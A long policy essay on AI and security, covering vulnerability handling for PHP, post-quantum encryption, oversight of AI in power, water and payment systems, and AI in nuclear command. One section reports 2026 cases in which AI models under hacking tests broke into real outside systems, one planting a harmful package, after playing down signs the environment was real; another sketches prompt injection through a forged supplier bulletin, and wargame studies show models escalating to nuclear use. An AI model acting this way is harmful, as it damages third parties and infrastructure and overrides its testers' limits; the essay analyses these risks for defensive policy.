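The most useful job for a trusted security body may be confirming vulnerability reports. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October, and in the same period worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision. Volker Dusch, a security engineer working with the PHP Foundation, also found fake evidence on social media, where several exploits shown in screenshots worked only on specially modified software.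 If a trusted body checked such claims once for everyone, thousands of administrators would no longer have to check them, badly, on their own.

After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write the repair. PHP's 2024 audit received money from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that supports shared software. The audit led to the discovery of the original problem, but there was then too little capacity to fix it. PHP's makers give it away, and most of the companies that earn money from it pay nothing. More scanning would only have added to the list of unfixed flaws. The order tells the White House budget office to look at whether existing federal grants could pay for detecting flaws, but a grant for repairing them would probably achieve more.

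A central list of unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target for thieves, and the NSA, as a spy agency, could exploit a flaw on the list before anyone repairs it. Software makers will withhold reports if they suspect the NSA of doing this. A rule could ban anyone from using a submitted flaw for attack and require that each flaw be reported to the software's maker within a fixed number of days. The NSA would lose some opportunities, but the clearinghouse would be much more credible.

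In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. They ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but this recommendation does little to favour their products.

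### Orders, early access and small operators

CISA can issue binding directives that require civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date, and Order 14409 directs it to use this power to speed up those agencies' defences. This is the simplest way to deal with organisations that are slow to fix flaws, but a directive does not bind a hospital, a water company or a state government. The Pentagon has separate instructions to strengthen its own systems.

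For everyone else, the order relies on help, such as giving trusted partners early access to some powerful models. The PHP Foundation used early access to scan PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026 through Alpha-Omega, a project that funds the security of shared software, but the working attack came to light only in the later audit. One scan with a strong model does not prove that a program is safe, so maintainers need lasting access to several tools and people who know the code.

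Early warnings also become harder to keep secret as more people receive them. If each of 100 organisations has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. In the table above, warning more organisations early protects more servers on the first day, but a leak removes the advantage for everyone not warned. Early recipients should therefore mainly be organisations that can protect many others, such as distributors, cloud hosts and firewall companies. A large bank, however important, is a weaker candidate because it protects only itself.

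The same reasoning applies to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which the order singles out for help with cyber tools. A clinic with no security staff gains little from a model that finds flaws in software the clinic cannot change. It gains more from a supplier that installs patches automatically, or a firewall that blocks attacks in the meantime. Old equipment is harder to protect. The security specialist Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and office appliances, some more than a decade old. He considers these low risk as long as outsiders cannot reach them. Helping small operators disconnect or replace such equipment would be tedious and fairly expensive, but it would reduce the number of exposed systems that will never be patched. CISA is supposed to organise this help with a much reduced staff.

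### Replacing encryption

Patching a server protects it from then on, but does nothing for messages that someone has already intercepted. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time with today's computers. A large quantum computer could solve the ones in common use, so NIST began publishing replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms, in 2024.

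On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA still told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and to remove several older methods, including some that websites widely use. These operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's standard.

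A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains how a threat can be distant and urgent at the same time. If information must stay secret for x years, switching to new encryption takes y years, and an attack on the old encryption is z years away, there is a problem whenever

$$x + y > z$$

*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later. An agency whose files must stay secret for 15 years, and which needs five years to switch to new encryption, is therefore already late if an attack that can break its current encryption arrives within 20 years. AI shortens the time until such an attack and, more importantly, makes that time harder to predict. A mathematical discovery can happen in a weekend, without the visible hardware that engineers take years to build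 for a quantum computer.

Quantum-resistant algorithms also rely on mathematics, and most are newer than the ones they replace. An AI system might find a weakness in one of them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore measures readiness by agility, meaning how easily an organisation can swap one algorithm for another. An organisation that spends five years building one new algorithm into all of its equipment may have to start again if a weakness is found. Making the algorithm replaceable costs more at first, but allows the organisation to fix the problem with an ordinary update.

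The announcement confused many people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. Officials had reason to withhold details that could help attackers repeat the discoveries, but an owner cannot set priorities from a warning about "some" systems. The NSA's list of methods to remove was the clear part of the message, and businesses outside government could start there.

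### When the intruder is a model under test

In 2026 AI models carried out some intrusions with no criminal or spy behind them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. In one case a model placed a harmful software package in a public repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

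Anthropic blamed the faulty set-up but also judged that its models had behaved recklessly, because they played down evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Better engineering of the set-up may therefore not be enough, because a model that ignores signs of a real victim may do the same in a customer's network.

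Telling a model that everything is a simulation also removes a reason for restraint. Testers do it to find out the most a model can do, and they learn little about that if the model refuses to attack anything. Their safest course is to keep the instruction and make sure the isolation holds whether or not the model treats the test as a simulation.

One barrier is too few. If the isolation fails in one test out of 1,000, a company that runs 10,000 tests a year should expect ten escapes a year. With a second barrier that fails equally rarely and for unrelated reasons, it should expect one a century. Two barriers that the same engineer configures from the same file may fail together, so the second would add less protection. A containment rule could require a physically separate network or an outbound block that a different team controls, an automatic stop when traffic leaves the test, and logs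 that investigators can read later.

Existing law is poorly suited to helping the victims. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who break in intentionally, and these developers intended a closed exercise. A victim could sue for negligence, but would have to show what the developer did wrong, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would remove much of this difficulty.

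Developers could object that strict liability would make them test less, which is also dangerous. This objection has some force for small research groups but little for a frontier company, which can afford a second barrier and is the only party able to install one. Negligence claims should also become easier, because after the summer of 2026 no developer can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable.

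### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Defenders have to fix every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one and loses little when an attempt fails. The WordPress and cPanel cases show that some attackers act within hours or days. Cheap AI agents with expert skills also make small targets worth attacking. A skilled human hacker is unlikely to spend a week on a village clinic, but running an agent for a week may cost less than the clinic would pay to get its records back.

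Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can scan a program before anyone uses it, and they can read their own source code, which outsiders can't do for many products. If defenders get the most capable models first, they can also fix flaws before attackers use the same models to find them. No mass attack on PHP had succeeded by late October, partly because its maintainers and distributors had ten weeks' notice.

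The long-run outcome depends on whether defenders can use up the supply of flaws. Suppose developers introduce c serious flaws a year into a large body of software and repair them at a rate r, measured as a fraction of the existing stock per year. The stock then settles at

$$F = \frac{c}{r}$$

With 1,000 new flaws a year and a yearly removal rate, r, of 0.5, about 2,000 flaws exist at any time and each survives two years on average. If AI raises r tenfold, the stock falls to 200 and the average flaw lasts about ten weeks. But if developers also use AI to write eight times as much code, with as many flaws per line, the stock rises to 1,600. Defenders then keep only about a fifth of the reduction, unless they scan even faster.

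The quality of AI-written code may matter as much as the power of AI scanners. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked research on more secure code generation fifth in importance. Governments buy a great deal of software, so they can refuse products whose makers have not scanned them for vulnerabilities, without needing a new law.

For the next few years, attackers will probably have the advantage, mainly against owners who patch slowly or cannot patch at all. Well-maintained software could become much safer than it was before AI, because its makers can use AI to find and repair flaws before release. These gains won't reach devices whose makers have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, and models that can attack those devices will keep getting cheaper.

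## Limits on AI that runs power, water and payment systems

Even if a utility keeps intruders out, the AI it installs can cause harm. Power and water companies run their machinery with operational technology, which means computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as valves, pumps and switches. If an AI model can control this equipment, one bad decision may cut off a city's electricity. Banks likewise have to decide which payments an AI may release or block before a person reviews them.

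In December 2025, cyber agencies from seven countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and Australia's cyber agency wrote the guidance, and the NSA and the FBI also took part. At the time, predictive models typically ran close to the machinery, while language models ran in the business offices, sometimes on data copied from the plant. The agencies expected equipment makers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can change how the machinery runs.

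### Advice, approval and automatic action

Suppose a transmission line will overload in 15 minutes unless somebody reroutes the power. An AI that only advises sends a warning to the control room. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of draft examples for the EU's AI Act, describes a system of this kind, which leaves the operator to switch loads and prevent the outage. If switching takes two minutes, the operator has up to 13 minutes to check the warning against the meters, which is enough to catch a false alarm. But if the AI misses the overload, it sends no warning, and the operator will notice the problem only if they monitor the meters even when there is no alert.

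An AI that needs approval before it acts proposes a plan, such as opening one switch and closing two others, and waits for an operator to approve it. The operator can stop a bad plan before it does harm, but first has to work out how the plan would affect the rest of the grid. If that takes ten minutes and four plans arrive together, the operator has time to check only one.

An AI that acts alone might reroute power within a second. The operator sees the result afterwards and can only limit the damage. If the AI has overloaded another line, protective equipment may disconnect that line too before anyone understands what the AI did first. CISA and its partners urge caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators know about them.

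These timings are invented, and real ones vary greatly. In general, a person can prevent the harm only if they can notice, understand and correct the mistake before it does damage.

### Why operators accept bad advice

Even an operator with enough time to check an AI's output may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to miss problems that a machine fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A control room where approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation would therefore encourage the bias.

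Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. If experienced grid operators did no better when approving an AI's plans, they would stop fewer than half of the bad ones. The numbers may not carry over to a control room, where a bad suggestion might come once a year instead of three times in ten, though that could make it even harder for operators to stay alert.

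The evidence from industry is thinner and more disputed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the grid example, this is the step from a warning to a ready-made plan. But few of these studies observed real operators in complex workplaces.

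In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. They did not find the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves routine performance but makes operators perform worse when the automation fails. Wickens and colleagues object that the test involved a failed valve in the simulated plant, not a failure of the software guiding the operators. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

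The nuclear study is decent evidence that automation that works properly does not make professionals worse at handling faults in the plant. It provides little evidence about whether they notice when the automation itself is wrong, and an approval rule depends on their noticing. Regulators could test this fairly cheaply by putting licensed crews in a simulator with an AI that occasionally gives bad advice.

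Adding a second person to check an automated system may not help much. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of hiring software, reviews flight-simulator experiments in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. People did better when they were responsible for the accuracy of the decision, or when researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system.

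### Unusual conditions and hostile inputs

A model learns from records of past operation, which contain few emergencies. A model that has balanced a grid through ordinary summers may do badly in a heatwave while two major lines are under repair, and its output may not show that it has become unreliable. Models can also become less accurate as a plant changes, which engineers call drift.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because such models can produce plausible falsehoods. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better results on common tasks do not prove much about rare ones. Better accuracy alone would also not answer the agencies' other objections, which are that it can be hard to trace why a model made a decision and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure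 requires.

An attacker can also steer an AI by hiding an instruction in material that the model is supposed to treat as information, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a water company's agent reads suppliers' service bulletins and can adjust the chemical dosing. A forged bulletin might contain an instruction to raise the dose. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has one, and a firewall may let the bulletin through because the company wants to receive bulletins. Attackers can similarly mislead a predictive model with false sensor readings or doctored training data.

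### Ten plants with the same model

Both kinds of failure are worse when many operators use the same model. Suppose an AI runs each of ten power plants, and each year has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake that shuts its plant for a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. Now suppose instead that all ten plants use one model with a hidden fault, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of being triggered and shutting every plant at once.

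| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of plant shutdowns per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one shutdown in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more plants are down at once, per year | About 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all ten plants fail in the same year | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 100 |

With the shared model, most years are better and the average is the same. But a grid normally has enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one large plant, and far too little to cover the loss of ten. Each plant's owner faces a 1 per cent risk either way, so no owner has a reason to pay more for a different model. Someone who oversees the whole grid has to deal with the shared risk. The agencies advise owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and to ask suppliers which models are inside their products. A regulator could collect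 these inventories and see how many plants depend on the same model.

Real cases fall somewhere between the two columns. If a shared fault caused only a tenth of each plant's failures, there would still be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of all ten plants failing together.

Buying from several developers offers only limited protection. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots and may fail on the same hostile inputs. A second model may also be worse. If half the plants switched to one that failed twice as often, the average would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 shutdowns per plant a year, although a fault in either model would then stop only five plants. Conventional controls are probably a more independent backup than another language model. Updating the plants one at a time also helps, but only against faults that appear soon after an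 update, not against a fault that first appears during a heatwave and affects every plant at once.

### Limits the AI cannot change

The most dependable safeguards work even if the model is completely wrong. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chemical protects water customers whatever the agent does, even if a forged bulletin misleads it. A relay that disconnects a line at a fixed current protects a grid in the same way. These limits have to be in separate equipment whose settings the AI cannot change. For payments, a limit has to apply to all copies of an agent together, because a thousand agents that may each release $10,000 can release $10 million in total.

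CISA and its partners also recommend designing the network so that data goes out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way back in. A fully one-way connection suits an AI that only advises, because an attacker who fools the AI must also fool a person to reach the machinery. An AI that acts alone has to send commands into the plant, so it can't use a one-way connection.

Any access an agent gets should be narrow. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked agent permission frameworks third in importance among all measures for AI security. Companies usually grant permissions to people with stable jobs, and an agent that inherits an employee's account can do everything that employee can. Gekker and colleagues propose giving each agent a temporary identity for a single task. An agent diagnosing a faulty pump could then read only that pump's sensors, and only for an hour.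 A record of the agent's actions would also show which task each action belonged to.

Permissions that require human approval again depend on people staying attentive. Gekker and colleagues expect people to tire of authorising actions they did not initiate and to start approving them automatically. They also warn against handing the review to another agent, because the two may make the same mistake. They suggest, as one alternative, letting an agent act tentatively and reversing the action if a reviewer refuses it. This could work for a payment that the bank has not yet sent, but not for chemicals already in the water. One of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, though narrow permissions were good security practice long before AI agents.

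To help operators respond to failures, the agencies advise them to log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity clearly distinct from any human user's. They also advise operators to decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skills that manual control requires, so the agencies recommend training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration sensors or their own senses. A utility could go further and regularly run a shift with the AI switched off, to find out before an emergency whether its staff can still run the plant by hand.

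The guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control of machinery without a human in the loop. All of it is voluntary.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. They will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original date was 2 August 2026, and one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Payment systems are not on the list, though banks have separate EU rules on digital resilience.

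*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and interrupt it. The Act's text, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, mentions a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". Customers keep drawing electricity after an operator stops the AI, so a grid needs other controls that can take over at once.

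The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret "safety component" narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is officially designated as a critical entity. The outage warning in the grid example therefore falls outside the rules. The Commission reasons that the warning is one precaution among several, and that a false one would not cause an outage. This overlooks the case where an operator has come to rely on the warnings and the system fails to give one. Forecasts of grid imbalance at 15-minute intervals are also excluded, even though the Commission accepts that errors in them can affect the grid's stability.

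Even the Commission's own examples of what is and isn't high-risk are hard to tell apart. An AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. A supplier could plausibly describe the same product either way, and the second description would save it a good deal of work.

The Act names automation bias and requires providers to help users stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a control room, the utility sets much of the context because it decides how many people are on shift and how many alarms each of them handles. The Act requires utilities to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to intervene, but even they will miss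 some alarms if they each have 200 to check.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A private utility therefore has an incentive to install its AI before the December 2027 cutoff. It may lose the exemption if it later replaces the underlying model, since it would struggle to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

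### When waiting for a person costs too much

Power grids have relied on automatic equipment for decades. Protective devices disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and waiting for a person would destroy equipment and could endanger lives, so a ban on automatic action would make the grid less safe. This supports automation in general but doesn't by itself justify using AI, because conventional automation follows fixed rules that engineers can test and certify. An AI that takes over such a fast task should have to outperform the existing equipment, which is much harder than outperforming a person.

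Many decisions allow minutes or hours, so a person could make them, at some cost in delay and wages. If e is the share of the AI's actions that are wrong, c the share of those that a reviewer catches, and L the loss from one wrong action, then the average benefit of approval per action is

$$V = e \times c \times L$$

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 actions, a reviewer catches 40 per cent of the mistakes, and a mistake costs $10 million. Requiring the reviewer's approval is worth $4,000 per action, and a utility should keep the requirement unless the delay and the reviewer's time cost more than that. If hard limits reduce the worst loss to $100,000, approval is worth only $40 per action, and the reviewer would probably be more useful elsewhere. Automation bias also reduces the value of approval, because a reviewer who catches only 10 per cent of the mistakes provides a quarter of the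 benefit at the same cost.

This calculation treats each mistake separately, so it understates the case for approval when one fault could affect many plants. Losing ten plants together does far more than ten times the damage of losing one, because it causes a blackout. Operators should therefore reserve human approval mainly for actions whose damage no physical limit can contain, and for changes that reach many sites at once, such as installing a new model. Banks already let software block suspicious card payments without human approval, since a wrongly blocked customer can call to have the card released. But shutting down a national payment network would affect everyone at once, so the people in charge should have to approve it even if an AI could decide faster.

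## Keeping nuclear decisions in human hands

A nuclear launch is the extreme case of an action whose damage cannot be physically limited. Nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight, so people have to catch a mistaken launch order before a crew carries it out. Hardly anyone wants an AI to order a launch, but AI is beginning to shape the reports from sensors, software and advisers that a leader with minutes to decide relies on.

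### From a sensor to a launch

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, follows the American version through an imagined Russian first strike. It has roughly six steps:

1. Sensing: satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and ground radars then track the missiles themselves.
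2. Assessment: officers check whether at least two independent kinds of sensor agree that an attack is under way.
3. Advice: commanders brief the president in a conference call and present options from a library of prepared plans.
4. Decision: the president alone can order a nuclear strike.
5. Authentication: the president proves his identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's command centre sends out a short encrypted order, which crews check against sealed codes.
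6. Launch: two people must act together, and most weapons have electronic locks that need a code of their own.

Software has helped with sensing since at least the 1970s, when American satellites automatically picked out missile exhaust from the background. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who reported that older, rule-based AI now combines early-warning data from several command centres. The Missile Defense Agency has tried newer algorithms that distinguish missile paths from clutter. For the advice step, Hays describes software that could simulate how an opponent might react to each option. AI could also help spot forged orders or reroute messages around a jammed link.

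Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision steps. Much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI, which gives designers some time to set limits. But interest is growing. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission of interpreting huge amounts of data.

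All six steps have to fit into the missiles' flight time if the president wants to launch before they land. Hays puts the warning at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for some attacks from submarines. The leader gets whatever time the other steps leave over:

$$D = T - t_a - t_x$$

The president has T − t_a − t_x to decide, where T is the warning time, t_a is the time for sensing, assessment and advice, and t_x is the time to authenticate the order and launch the missiles. Suppose t_a and t_x are ten minutes each. A 30-minute warning then leaves ten minutes for the decision, and a 15-minute warning is five minutes too short for the other steps alone. If AI halves t_a, the president has 15 minutes in the first case and still none in the second.

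This deadline applies only to a state that intends to fire before it is hit. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions, or only after the whole attack is over.

### Why most alarms are false

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and unreliable. He also expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly judged that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds, which the system classified as rocket exhaust.

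The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, asks what Petrov would have done if a modern AI system had shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Nobody can know, and better software might have recognised the sunlight. But the words "high confidence" would have told him less than they seem to, because nuclear attacks are so rare. The chance that an alarm is real is approximately

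$$P = \frac{a \times d}{a \times d + n \times f}$$

where a is the chance of an attack in a given period, d the share of attacks that the system detects, n the number of harmless events it examines in that period, and f the share of those that it wrongly calls an attack.

Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as test launches, fires and reflections, and mistakes one of them for an attack. Suppose it would also detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and the chance of an attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000. Although the system is right about 99.99 per cent of harmless events, it produces one false alarm a year and a true one about once in 1,000 years, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false.

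The table applies the same invented numbers to other cases. The chance of an attack during the crisis week is 1 in 100. A second, independent kind of sensor repeats the first one's false alarm one time in 1,000. I assume it does so one time in ten if a single AI model interprets the data from both sensors.

| | Chance an alarm is real, ordinary year | Chance an alarm is real, crisis week |
|---|---|---|
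| One detector | 0.1% | 34% |
| One detector with a hundredth of the false alarms | 9% | 98% |
| Two independent kinds of sensor | 49% | 99.8% |
| Two kinds of sensor, one AI model interpreting both | 1% | 84% |

Adding a second, independent sensor helps more than making the first one 100 times better, which supports the American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. Most of that benefit disappears if both sets of data pass through one model that can make the same mistake with both. An engineer who merges the data to save time could therefore weaken the rule without formally breaking it.

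The crisis column is probably too optimistic because it uses the usual rate of harmless events. In a real crisis, both sides move missiles, hold exercises and jam each other's equipment, so there is more to misread.

The answer depends heavily on the chance of an attack, a, which no sensor measures. Petrov estimated it from what he knew about how a war would begin. An AI model would have trouble learning to make this estimate from data, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so its examples of attacks have to come from tests and simulations.

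### More danger without launch authority

An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing an AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risks of an unintended launch. AI could contribute to a war in several other ways.

An enemy might corrupt the warnings. In Hays's scenario, the crisis follows months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison the data used to train AI models. A poisoned model could pass its ordinary tests and still misclassify a specific signal. Allies who share warning data could also spread the same false alarm, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

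People may also defer to a machine that is wrong, as the radiologists did in the experiment on mammograms. Radiologists eventually find out which patients had cancer, but an officer who has never seen a real attack has no true alarms against which to judge the software. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI throughout the command system may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Several people may each assume that somebody else checked a conclusion, and the president may then hear it without any of the doubts.

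AI could lead leaders to decide faster even when it is meant to give them more time. Some participants in the Federation's workshop feared that rapid analysis would encourage leaders to act sooner. If a briefing is ready after five minutes instead of ten, advisers may want an answer five minutes earlier. Hays compares the danger to the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew had little time to deliberate.

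Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles is a different kind of danger, because it could make a first strike look possible. These weapons deter an attack because an enemy can't find them all. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea. If its rival has a 10 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all four is 1 in 10,000. At 50 per cent it is 1 in 16, and at 90 per cent it is about two in three. The real chance of locating all four would probably be higher, because a sensor network that works well against one submarine would probably work well against the others.

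Even then, the attacker would have to destroy all four submarines at nearly the same moment. Similarly, an attacker who finds 95 of 100 mobile launchers still faces five nuclear missiles. Seawater limits what any sensor can detect, but navies keep their tracking abilities secret. Outsiders cannot say how much AI has improved those abilities, and the government that owns the submarines cannot measure its rival's ability either. A government that fears the worst may put more missiles on alert or plan to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

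A cyberattack could cause a similar fear. Some American satellites that carry nuclear orders are used mostly for ordinary military messages, so an AI agent sent to disrupt an army's communications might also cut a nuclear link. An agent could also do this without instructions. In 2026, several companies' models entered outside systems without being told to. The government under attack would have minutes to guess whether its rival had ordered the attack.

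### What simulated crises have found

Researchers have tested how language models make or recommend such decisions. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same simulated US–China crisis, without nuclear options. The models were often more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

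*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and there was a small chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the player had chosen.

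At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Threats to attack the enemy's homeland occurred in 76 per cent. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times, twice because of the random accidents. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who tests a model in a calm setting and then relies on it in a crisis.

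The 95 per cent figure is much weaker evidence about real wars. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A player who made concessions usually moved closer to defeat. In some scenarios, the models were also told that an opportunity might not come again. Escalation was therefore often a good strategy, and nobody died when a model lost. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, as Payne acknowledges.

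Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different design. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options. They varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

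Part of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 choices, counting both players. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being to use nuclear weapons, 47 per cent of the games would include nuclear use. The scoring rules and the desperate scenarios probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may reflect real doctrines. They also cite an experiment by Touchent in which some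 models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A president who hears one answer from a model cannot tell whether another run would have produced the opposite. A command centre would not keep a human adviser who was that inconsistent. But consistency alone would not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

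Neither study included a human decision-maker, so neither shows what happens when a frightened official receives a model's advice. The official might ignore it or use it to justify a decision already made. A game also cannot reproduce the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. A more useful experiment would put serving officers through the same simulated crisis with good AI advice, bad AI advice or no AI advice, and compare their decisions.

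### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision itself, but their agreement does not mention the actions that inform it. An AI could therefore write the entire threat assessment that a leader reads without breaching the 2024 agreement, while the 2022 statement requires human control over at least the critical parts of that assessment.

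| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's order | Statute, but worded as a statement of policy |

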